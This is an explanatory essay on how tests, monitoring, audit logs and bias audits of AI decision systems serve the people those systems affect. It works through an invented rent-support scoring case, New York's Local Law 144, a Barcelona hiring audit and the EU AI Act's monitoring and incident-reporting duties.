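# Testing, monitoring and audit logs of AI systems: what they give the people affected

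## Who holds the records of an AI decision, and who lives with it

Many organisations use AI systems to help make decisions about people. These systems take in data about a person and produce an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that the organisation acts on. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), employers use them to screen CVs, rank candidates, rate performance and support decisions on promotion or dismissal. Lenders, schools, police forces and border agencies use their own versions.

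The organisations behind AI systems test them by measuring their behaviour on a set of cases, before or after release. They monitor the systems by repeating these measurements during use, with a rule for when someone must step in. The software also keeps a log, a record it writes automatically each time it runs. An engineer with access to the log can often reconstruct what the system did in a particular case, but the person whose application it scored usually has only a letter about the decision.

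### The parties to a decision

The provider of an AI system is the organisation that builds it or puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as an employer, an agency or a hospital. "Operator" covers both where the difference does not matter. The frontline user is the employee who works with the output when a decision is made, such as a caseworker, a nurse or a recruiter. The affected person is the one the output concerns, who usually has no access to the system.

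What each of them can see depends on which records exist and where they are kept. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records from a system, which show how it actually ran (inputs, results, the actions people took through its interface), from records about a system, which cover how people commissioned, built and checked it (test data, risk assessments, staff manuals). Records about a system mostly start with the provider, who knows the design and the test results but may never see a live case unless the deployer sends data back. Records from a system accumulate where it runs, which normally gives the deployer the widest view of real decisions, though often without the code or the test data behind them. The frontline user sees one case at a time, as a screen with a score and perhaps some documents. The affected person sees what she sent in and what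 came back, and may not know that software was involved. This access varies with the contract. If the deployer rents the software as an online service, the provider may hold the logs as well.

Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) quotes the European Commission's guidelines of November 2026 on AI transparency duties, which define the deployer as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used. That role "does not necessarily require technical control", so an agency can be the deployer of software whose code it has never seen. In draft guidance that Legal 500 describes, the Commission looks at how much a system actually influences a decision, and a system may still be classed as high-risk even if a person formally makes the decision.

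### An invented case: rent support

The city, office and applicant in this case are invented. The office receives 10,000 applications for rent support a month and uses a score to decide them. The score adds 2 points for each documented month of rent arrears and 1 point for each dependant, and subtracts 1 point for each €100 of monthly income above €1,000. The office refuses applications that score below 6. A software company supplies the score and the upload form, so the company is the provider and the office is the deployer. A caseworker at the office handles the applicant's file.

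One applicant is three months behind with her rent, has two dependants and earns €1,100 a month. She uploads proof of all three months, but the form saves proof of only two.

| | What the system received | Her real circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Months of arrears (2 points each) | 2 months: 4 points | 3 months: 6 points |
| Dependants (1 point each) | 2 dependants: 2 points | 2 dependants: 2 points |
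| Income above €1,000 (minus 1 point per €100) | €100: minus 1 point | €100: minus 1 point |
| Score | 5 | 7 |
| Result | Refusal | Support |

The same fault wrongly refuses 200 people a month, or 2 in every 100 applicants. If nobody finds it, that adds up to 2,400 people over a year.

Each party in the case has accurate but incomplete information. The company knows the formula and can show that it adds up correctly. The office has a log entry with two months, two dependants, €1,100 and a 5. The caseworker sees the 5 and two documents that match it. The applicant knows that she sent three documents, but she can't tell that the system counted only two, and nothing in the operators' own records shows that there was a third.

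The formula is far simpler than most scoring software, and may be too simple to count as an AI system in law. It is deliberately simple so that anyone can check the reason for the refusal without having to understand a model with millions of learned settings. If the applicant has trouble getting this decision corrected, she would probably have more with a more complex system.

### From the operators' records to the applicant

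Anyone who offers tests, monitoring and logs as transparency towards the public relies on an argument. It needs four premises:

1. The records hold what mattered in the person's case.
2. She can obtain them.
3. She can understand and use them.
4. Someone able to change the outcome must answer her.

If all four premises hold, a system that its operators test, monitor and log is transparent to the people it affects. If any one fails, the conclusion does not follow, however strong the evidence for the others. Good logging supports only the first premise.

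Even the first premise is less certain than it looks. Chappidi and colleagues build on the work of Philip Agre, who studied in the 1990s how organisations reshape work so that computers can track it. On this view, computers record representations that people have chosen beforehand, not neutral facts. The rent-support score counts documented months, so the log contains the number of documents but not the number of months she was in arrears. The entry correctly records what the system received, but Chappidi and colleagues call a record accurate only if it is correct, complete and representative. Hers is incomplete, and nothing in it shows that months are missing.

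If she obtained the log entry, she would recognise the "2" as wrong, but she could not tell from it that one more month would lift her over the threshold. With only the formula, she could work out that she deserves a 7, but not where the office made its mistake. Either would help her, but she needs both to prove her case. The entry comes from the deployer's log, and the formula originates in the provider's documentation. She also has to be able to understand them, and what makes sense to an engineer may not make sense to her. Chappidi and colleagues treat comprehensibility as relative to whoever receives the account.

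Of the four premises, the requirement of an answer is the most open to dispute. On a strict reading, transparency does not require anyone to respond, and the first three premises are enough. But an applicant who sees the "2", understands it, complains and hears nothing still has no rent support, and people want to see into decisions in large part because they want to contest them. Keeping the answer as a separate premise makes it possible to say exactly which part is missing.

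There is also an argument that she doesn't need to see the records. Chappidi and colleagues point out that operators use records to repair faults and prevent repeats. If monitoring led the office to the faulty form, its staff could fix it and reopen all 200 of that month's refusals, and she would benefit from a log she never read. That would be a good result, but it would depend entirely on the office noticing the fault, and the system would be transparent to the office rather than to her.

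### Accountability, and who the forum is

The requirement to give an answer is part of accountability, a term long used in the study of government. Chappidi and colleagues, like others who write about algorithms, take their definition from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article on European Union governance. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

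Under this definition, a statement that an organisation issues voluntarily does not count as accountability, because the actor must have an obligation to give an account. A report to the general public does not count either, because the account must go to a specific forum. Some scholars would leave out consequences and require only reporting and debate. Bovens keeps them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody imposes, separates accountability from a non-committal supply of information. A forum needs information, but transparency alone is not enough, because publishing information does not oblige anyone to examine it.

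Bovens lists five kinds of forum: political ones such as parliaments, voters and the press; courts; administrative bodies such as auditors, inspectors and ombudsmen; professional peers; and social forums, by which he means interest groups, clients and citizens. In the rent-support case, the forum for test results would be the office's managers or an auditor, and the forum for the log would be whoever maintains the software. Forums want different information, and an organisation that answers to several has what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. An auditor would want to know what share of refusals is wrong, and a file that satisfies the auditor may not show what happened to the applicant's third month, which is what she wants to know.

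She would be a forum herself only if she could question the office and her judgement had some effect. Bovens doubted that groups of clients and citizens usually meet these conditions, since they often lack the power to judge or sanction. But another body can be the forum instead. Bovens speaks of consequences rather than sanctions partly to include ombudsmen, many of whom secure redress without being able to formally punish anyone. The consequences may also come from a different body than the one that asked the questions. The fourth premise can therefore hold if she can get some forum to act and the office must answer its questions about her file.

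Outsiders also struggle to work out who contributed what to a decision, which is known as the problem of many hands. The company wrote the form, the office bought it, and the caseworker sent the letter. Of the remedies Bovens discusses, the most useful to an applicant is corporate accountability, where the forum holds the organisation as a whole to account without having to find the individual at fault. The office would answer for the refusal no matter whose software lost the document. This fits the Commission's idea of a deployer as the party responsible for the system's use.

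Records that affected people never use may still have an effect. Bovens's article describes how school inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK put their reports online. There was little evidence that many parents acted on them, yet local head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. Perhaps publishing an error rate would similarly push a city office to fix its form. That would help next month's applicants, but an earlier refusal would stand until somebody looked at the file.

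### Two European laws and a postponed timetable

The law determines which records a person may ask for and who else may ask. In the European Union, two regulations matter most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026), covers organisations whether or not they use AI. They must keep records of how they process personal data, and regulators can demand these records. Individuals can make an access request for the data about themselves, which is the obvious way for the applicant to get the "2".

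That route may change slightly. On 21 October 2026 the member states' governments announced a common position on simplifying the data protection rules (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that under this position an organisation could treat an access request as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention", for example where someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. A single request from a refused tenant is nothing like that example, and 200 tenants asking once each do not obviously match it either. But the organisation that holds the records would be the first to judge the requester's motives. Negotiations with the European Parliament were to begin once the Parliament had settled its own position.

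The AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, sets duties according to the risk a system poses, with the heaviest for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are AI components of products such as medical devices and vehicles. Annex III of the Act lists the rest, known as stand-alone systems. Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026) gives recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement, education and border control as examples. The list also includes eligibility for essential public benefits, which would presumably cover rent support. Operators of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, document the system, keep automatic logs and arrange human oversight. A separate article of the Act covers explanations to affected people.

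The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the start of the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in products to 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, the dates moved because the technical standards and the national supervisory authorities were late, and keeping to the old date risked a significant rise in costs. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, with updates to October 2026) records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

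EDRi, a digital-rights campaign group, objects in *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) that the delay lengthens the time people live with these systems without the Act's protections. Gibson Dunn in effect answers that the core obligations remain and only their start date has changed. EDRi also objects that providers who classify a system in a sensitive area as not high-risk can now give less information about it when they enter it in a public EU database, as they must still do. This bears more directly on the applicant, because an affected person can read a public database without permission, whereas much of the paperwork under the postponed duties would go to regulators.

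If a high-risk system was on the market before the new date, the duties apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city that bought its scoring tool before December 2027 could therefore run it unchanged until August 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements, though the GDPR would apply throughout. A private employer with an equally old recruitment tool would have no deadline unless the tool's design changed significantly.

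The amended Act also lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, request the documents that operators must keep. They make the request to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that supervises AI systems, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer where necessary. Only public bodies have this power. A refused applicant can complain to one of them, but if it decides that it needs the documents, they go to that body rather than to her.

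## Tests and audits: what a group result tells one person

The documents that a public body could request about a rent-support score would probably include test results and perhaps an audit report. People often use "test" and "audit" interchangeably, but a test only measures what a system does. The software company might, for example, run its formula on 1,000 past applications and count the correct answers. Auditors examine a system, or the organisation using it, against a stated standard. They may run tests, read contracts, interview staff and check whether anyone acted on earlier results. A test alone could show the public body that it refuses 52% of applicants, but it would need a standard to conclude that 52% is too many.

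Tests and audits don't cover steps that the examiner leaves out. If a company tests its formula on files in which someone has already counted the months of arrears, it could truthfully publish a perfect result while its upload form kept losing documents.

### Who audits, and what they can see

In an internal audit, the provider or deployer uses its own staff. In a commissioned audit, it chooses and pays an outside firm. An independent audit is done by someone the provider or deployer neither chose nor pays, such as a regulator, a public auditor or a university researcher. Internal auditors can usually see the most, but their employer decides what becomes public. Independent auditors are freer to publish, but they can often examine only what is visible from outside.

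Lawmakers and firms use "independent" more loosely. New York City's law on hiring software requires an independent auditor, and *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes this auditor as an expert with no financial stake in the company or the outcome. But the employer hires that expert, so the audit is commissioned.

Auditors also differ in what they can examine. With query-only access, often called black-box access, they can submit inputs and look at the outputs. Access to the model lets them read its code or formula and its settings. Access to data gives them records of real cases, and access to the organisation lets them read its contracts and instructions and speak to its staff. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, cites a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues, who argue that query-only access is not enough for a rigorous audit. They want auditors to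 see inside the model and to have information about how the organisation developed and uses it.

The most useful kind of access depends on where the fault is. In the rent-support case, neither the formula nor the office's data would reveal the lost documents. An auditor with query-only access could find the fault by submitting test applications with three documents through the public form and checking the results. If each application had a 2 in 100 chance of triggering the fault, about 150 applications would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The office would have to agree to the test, since an outsider who tried it without permission might be making false claims for public money.

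Test applications would not reveal who had already lost support. To find those people, the auditor would have to contact refused applicants and ask what they sent. The office refuses 5,200 people a month, 200 of them wrongly, so a random sample of 300 refusals would contain about 12 wrong ones.

### The impact ratio in the invented case

Audits for discrimination often rely on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Wright and colleagues explain that under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 creates a presumption that disparate impact may be occurring and that someone should investigate. Disparate impact means a practice puts a group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it.

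Suppose the office's 10,000 monthly applicants fall into two groups, A and B, and 160 of the 200 people wrongly refused because of the faulty form belong to group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Approvals | 3,000 (50%) | 1,800 (45%) |
| Wrong refusals | 40 | 160 |
| Approvals without the fault | 3,040 (50.7%) | 1,960 (49%) |

The office would measure a ratio of 45% to 50%, or 0.90, which is above 0.8. Without the fault, the ratio would be 0.97. Nobody at the office can tell that the fault lowered it, because they would already need to know about the errors to calculate the 0.97.

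The ratio can therefore be good even when many people are harmed. In group B, about 1 in 12 of the people who qualified for support did not get it, against 1 in 76 in group A. If group A's figures stayed the same, the form could wrongly refuse as many as 360 people in group B every month before the ratio dropped below 0.8. If the form wrongly refused 300 more people in group A instead, the ratio would improve to 1.00, even though the office would be making more mistakes. The ratio only compares the groups, so it does not reflect errors that affect both equally.

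Suppose the refused applicant belongs to group B. She would learn from the published figures that the office approves 45% of her group and 50% of the other, but not whether her own refusal was one of the 160 wrong ones. Even someone who knew that number could tell her only that about 1 in 14 refusals in her group was wrong. A ratio of 0.7 would not show whether her refusal was wrong either, since she might be one of the many who do not qualify. But it would give her a reason to ask and a comparison she could not have made herself, because she sees only one of the office's 10,000 decisions.

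### New York's bias audits

New York City has tried to make such ratios available to the people they concern. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023.

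The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law does not require ratios by age or disability. According to the law firm Littler, DCWP's guidance lets one audit span several types of job, so a published ratio may combine, for example, cashiers and managers. If an employer has too little demographic data on its real candidates, the guidance lets the auditor advise whether to use synthetic test data, so the ratio may not be based on real candidates.

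The employer posts a summary of the latest audit on its website, and the city does not collect the summaries in one place. The employer must tell candidates that a tool will assess them and which qualifications and characteristics it will consider. Candidates can also ask in writing what type of data the tool collects and where the data comes from. This is all general information about the tool, and the law does not entitle a rejected candidate to her score or rank, or to know whether the tool was the reason she was rejected.

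The law also sets no pass mark for the compulsory bias audit. Ogletree Deakins' *New York City Releases New Guidance on Law* quotes DCWP's explanation that the law does not "require any specific actions based on the results of a bias ...". An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met the requirement to publish, although it may be liable under other laws against discrimination. Local Law 144's standard is procedural and covers who does the calculation, how often, and where the employer posts the result.

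Candidates cannot count on another way to apply. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to "opt out" by requesting an alternative selection process or an accommodation. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, written while the rules were still in draft, describes a right to request alternative methods. But Wright and colleagues note that the employer does not have to grant the request unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability. By their account, the law assumes that informed job seekers will avoid employers with unfair tools, which will push employers and vendors towards fairer ones. A candidate who dislikes a published ratio can decline to apply, but that is a hard choice for someone who needs a job. She also has to make it without knowing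 how biased human reviewers are, since no law obliges employers to disclose that.

### Null compliance

Whether the law covers a tool depends on how much weight the employer gives it. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. If an employer gives a tool's score 30% of the weight and an interview 40%, the tool would normally not be covered. Another employer could use the same software, give the score 50% and be covered by the law, and candidates would not see the weights in either case.

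Soon after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues worked with 155 student investigators, who acted as job seekers and searched for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports for 18 employers (about 5%) and notices for 13 (about 3%).

Wright and colleagues argue that these numbers cannot be read as mass disobedience. They introduce the term null compliance for a situation in which a missing report cannot count as a violation, because outsiders lack the information to say whether the law applied. An employer with no report may not use a tool at all, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool falls outside the rules, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may even have a finished report and have chosen not to publish it. The 5% is therefore a rate of publication, and the rate of compliance is unknown.

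Employers' discretion may also explain why nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8. Wright and colleagues calculate that penalties under the law come to at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer with a bad ratio might therefore risk the penalty rather than publish evidence for a lawsuit. Alternatively, employers with fairer tools may have been quicker to publish. The published reports are not enough to distinguish these explanations, because they include only the employers that chose to publish.

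### When the auditors checked the enforcers

Employers' discretion would matter less if someone else checked their choices. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* web page invites the public to report employers that skip the audit or the other requirements. But candidates who don't know that an employer used a tool can't report it, and the law gives them no right to sue. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told a City Council committee that the department she then led had not received a significant number of complaints. She also said that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and that the administration that enacted the law had given it no new resources to fill the gap.

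In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that found DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 ineffective. The auditors tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's public information line. DLA Piper reports that 75% of their test calls about hiring tools were misrouted and never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that staff told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about. When complaints are misdirected like this, a small number of them is poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

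The Comptroller's staff also repeated DCWP's review of the published bias audits of 32 companies. DCWP had identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential violations, which no one had yet fully investigated. Timko and Schmidt write that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. The 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with published audits, so the comparison leaves out every employer that published nothing.

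The Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows DCWP to enforce it proactively but that DCWP rarely did so, whereas Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources made it rely mainly on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking and more thorough reviews of bias audits. It declined to research why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had listed. Those refusals leave most of the burden of reporting violations on candidates, who have the least information about the tools.

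Enforcement may become stronger. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive DCWP, with more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. In September 2026 he announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. WilmerHale lists Local Law 144 among the laws DCWP enforces. DCWP's largest recent settlement, $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash, concerned workers' pay. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that DCWP and two other city agencies declared on 1 October 2026 that relying on an algorithm does not excuse anyone for breaking the law. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires the city to study how such tools affect employees. But Local Law 144, as WilmerHale summarises it, still requires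 only an audit, publication and notices.

A change in New York law may help individuals more. In December 2025 the state wrote disparate impact into its human rights law as a basis for employment claims, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains. A rejected candidate can point to a tool's effect without proving that anyone meant to discriminate, and the employer then has to show that the tool is job-related and necessary. State courts had largely accepted such claims already, but the amendment still matters because President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority. A poor ratio on an employer's website could support a state claim, which gives employers another reason not to post one.

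### Barcelona: equal totals, unequal steps

Galdón-Clavell's audit in Barcelona covered far more of the process than a New York bias audit would. Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches job seekers with employers' vacancies. Its staff search for candidates on TalentClue, a private vendor's platform. Galdón-Clavell's own firm, Eticas, carried out the audit as part of an EU-funded research project, whose funding conditions limited the audit to bias and fairness. The agency cooperated and supplied about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so one person can appear many times.

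The audit followed the candidates through seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches the platform.
5. The platform returns a set of profiles.
6. The analyst picks a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews and chooses.

Men and women seem to do equally well over the whole hiring process. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But shortlisting rates varied with the kind of job.

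| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men for low-paid and part-time work but worse for better-paid and full-time jobs. An overall figure averages out this difference. In 15 of 20 sectors, the agency also matched women to vacancies with lower minimum salaries than those it matched to men.

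The data included no candidates aged 55 and over, although that age group makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. Galdón-Clavell cannot say whether the agency failed to reach them, searches excluded them or someone removed them when cleaning the dataset. Only 285 entries belonged to non-binary candidates. About 10 of these led to a shortlist and none to a referral to an employer. Because the group is so small, she treats this result only as an indication.

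The results for women are firmer, but they do not prove discrimination. The data did not include qualifications or work experience, so some of the gap could reflect differences between candidates. Gender information was also missing from 24% of records. The significance tests treat entries as separate cases, so if the same people appear repeatedly, the results are probably less certain than the reported probabilities suggest. A benchmark of 0.8 also separates 0.79 from 0.83, although they describe fairly similar gaps.

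The date of an audit can matter as much as its method. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. An auditor who looked only at 2022 data would have reported a small gap, which would have been of little use to a woman who applied in 2017.

Galdón-Clavell could not determine how much the software, the analysts and the pool of candidates each contributed to the differences, even though the auditors had five years of data and access to the organisation. The vendor did not disclose to the agency or the auditors how TalentClue matches and ranks candidates, what weight it gives each signal, or the results of any fairness tests it had run. The agency's analysts did not record their keywords or their reasons for leaving someone out, and nobody recorded which profiles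 the platform had failed to return. If a candidate had asked why she was not on a shortlist, the agency would have had no record to consult.

Galdón-Clavell argues that a New York-style compliance audit, limited to overall selection rates, would have found the system non-discriminatory. This is slightly unfair, because New York's law requires ratios, including ratios for sex combined with race or ethnicity, and does not require a conclusion. But a reader who saw only the overall figures for men and women would have had no reason to suspect a problem with full-time jobs.

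### The charge of audit-washing

Critics use the term audit-washing for audits that make an operator look accountable without exposing it to real scrutiny. The term could apply to New York's bias audits because the employer decides whether the law applies, hires the auditor and need not change anything in response to the result. The Comptroller's staff also found possible faults in published audits that DCWP had mostly accepted. Hiring-software vendors have faced similar criticism. Galdón-Clavell cites Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues (2020), who identified gaps between what vendors claimed about tackling discrimination and the evidence they offered.

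None of this proves that employers meant to mislead anyone. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that Local Law 144 increased public information about some hiring tools and created a market for auditors. Weak audits may lead to stronger ones, and without the law employers would probably publish fewer ratios.

Defenders of auditing can also point to faults that no individual could have found. Galdón-Clavell mentions a 2015 study by Datta and colleagues, who used automated experiments on online advertising and found that women saw fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs. A woman who never sees an advertisement doesn't know she has missed it, so no complaints procedure would help her. The same is true of the candidates in Barcelona, who knew at most that they had not got a particular job. It took thousands of entries to show that women were less likely to reach the shortlist for full-time work.

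This is a good argument for audits in which outsiders choose the question and have the means to answer it. Datta and colleagues could generate their own cases, Galdón-Clavell had the agency's records, and the Comptroller's staff could make test calls and inspect DCWP's files. It is a much weaker argument for a bias audit whose scope the employer controls. Sometimes the auditor's access is settled years earlier, when an organisation buys the software. Galdón-Clavell therefore recommends that public agencies make access to documentation, operational data and test results a condition of purchase. Barcelona Activa could not give its auditors information that its vendor had never provided. This condition would also help an agency answer candidates' questions, if it kept records of its own staff's choices.

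Even a thorough audit may come too late for the people whose cases it examines. Galdón-Clavell published her results in 2026, four years after the last decisions she studied, and her recommendations are for organisations and regulators. A woman whom an analyst passed over in 2018 could not use the results to find out what happened to her application. The results might support a wider claim of discrimination, or prompt an organisation to reopen old cases, as the Dutch government did when it repaid students after audits of its checks for grant fraud.

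In the rent-support case, auditors who contacted 300 refused applicants would find about 12 people with a missing document, and the office could pay those 12 at once. The other 188 or so would get their money only if the office then went looking for them.

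## Monitoring after release: which errors it catches and who is told

In 2018 an analyst in Barcelona passed over a woman who might have fared better if someone had checked the shortlists every month instead of years later. A test covers one set of cases at one time. Monitoring checks cases as they arrive, continues as the applicants, staff and software change, and includes a rule for when someone must act.

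Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) use "monitoring" more loosely in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, to mean any type of measurement after release. That definition suits a survey of the field, but it includes an office that draws a chart every month and never looks at it, and an applicant benefits only if somebody has to respond to the chart.

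### Setting an alarm

To monitor the rent-support score, the office first picks an indicator, a number it can calculate regularly. The approval rate is an obvious choice because the office already has it. The office then needs a baseline, which is the 50% approval rate from before the upload form began losing documents. It sets the alarm threshold, the size of change that requires a response, at a fall of 3 percentage points. Finally, someone must have the job of responding and the power to open files or stop the system.

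The faulty form wrongly refuses 200 people a month, which cuts monthly approvals from 5,000 to 4,800, or from 50% to 48%. Nobody has to act on this 2-point fall, because the threshold is 3 points, or 300 wrongful refusals a month.

Setting the alarm so high might be reasonable, because approval rates vary by chance and staff who have to investigate every small dip will soon stop taking the alarm seriously. But with 10,000 applicants a month, chance typically moves the rate by only about half a point. If nothing else changed, different thresholds would perform as follows.

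| Alarm goes off at a fall of | Chance of catching the fault in a given month | False alarms when nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2% | Almost never |
| 2 points | 50% | About 1 month in 30,000 |
| 1.5 points | 84% | About 1 month in 740 |
| 1 point | 98% | About 1 month in 44 |

In a real office, the rate would also change with the seasons or when a large employer closed, so false alarms would be more common than this. With a threshold of 1.5 points, someone would probably still have been alerted to the fault within a month or two.

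The choice of indicator also affects whether monitoring catches the fault. In group B, the fault cuts approvals from 49% to 45%, so the alarm would have gone off if the office had applied the same 3-point threshold to each group separately. The office could also compare the number of documents applicants send with the number the form saves, and investigate any difference. That would lead it to the form, but the office would only make this check if someone had already thought that the form might lose documents.

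The baseline can also hide a fault. If the form had lost documents from its first day, the baseline would be 48% and the office would have no fall to detect. If the office compared each month only with the one before, it would see one small dip and then a steady rate.

Comparing each month with the previous one also hides drift, a gradual change in the people or conditions a system deals with that makes it less accurate even if nobody alters the software. Suppose wages rise only as fast as prices. A tenant with three months of arrears, four dependants and an income of €1,400 scores 6 and gets support. When her pay rises to €1,500, she scores 5 and no longer qualifies, although she can afford no more than before. If this lowered the approval rate by 0.3 percentage points a month, the rate would be 3 points lower after ten months, but no monthly fall would come close to the threshold.

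An alarm achieves little unless the office has decided what to do when it goes off. A usable rule might give the head of casework five working days to contact 300 refused applicants and ask what they sent. One participant in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

### The missing-outcome problem

A change in the approval rate suggests that something is different, but it doesn't show whether the decisions are right. To check that, the office has to compare its decisions with what happened to people afterwards, and it mostly has this information for the people it approved. If it wrongly approves someone, it keeps paying her, and a later check of her income may expose the mistake. If it wrongly refuses someone, she may borrow from her family, move somewhere cheaper or lose her home, and the office is unlikely to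 hear about it.

This is the missing-outcome problem, which researchers also call the selective labels problem. Lenders are familiar with it because they can see whether borrowers repay, but not whether the people they turned down would have repaid.

Suppose the office rechecks 500 approvals and finds 10 mistakes. It can truthfully report that 98% of them were right, but it hasn't rechecked any of the 5,200 refusals, nearly 4% of which are wrong. Managers might also respond to the 10 mistakes by raising the pass mark from 6 to 7. The next recheck would probably find a lower error rate, but it would not include the people newly refused. Monitoring that collects evidence on only one type of error can therefore encourage an office to make more of the other.

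The office could check a random sample of refusals, but this takes staff time and finds wrongly refused people whom it then has to pay. Complaints and appeals take less staff time because the refused person supplies the missing information. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes two invented cases in which people's reports prompt an investigation. In one, a bank customer follows a chatbot's mortgage advice, learns from the bank's underwriters that the product is unsuitable, and complains. In the other, a patient safety office notices a cluster of reports about late follow-up of abnormal test results. An AI assistant had drafted the visit notes in many of these cases.

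The bank customer finds out about the bad advice because a second department looks at the case. No second department looks at the rent-support applicant's case, and the applicant doesn't know that the form lost a document. Suppose 1 in 10 of the 200 wrongly refused people complain anyway. Their 20 complaints arrive among others from people the office refused correctly. A caseworker could ask each of the 20 for the missing document and correct the decision without anyone realising the form is at fault. But if staff record why they changed each decision, 20 corrections a month for the same reason would be a much clearer signal than a 2-point fall in approvals.

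Complaints are also a poor sample of errors, as they were for New York's hiring tools. A fault that mainly affects people who have little time or speak the language poorly may produce few complaints. Sometimes people have nowhere suitable to complain. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) describes a follow-up report in which the New York State Comptroller found that New York City still had no formal process for public concerns about its AI systems. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to create one. The city was due to set up the office by June 2026, and by late summer it had budgeted for six posts but announced nothing more.

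### Reports under Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after they go on the market and to include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. Providers must collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its life to check that it still complies with the Act. Deployers hold much of this data, so the Act also requires them to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and pass on relevant information.

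Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. These include deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that the system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority informs the public bodies that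 protect them.

Neither article requires anyone to inform the person who was harmed. She can complain to the authority herself under Article 85, but she would first have to know or suspect that something had gone wrong.

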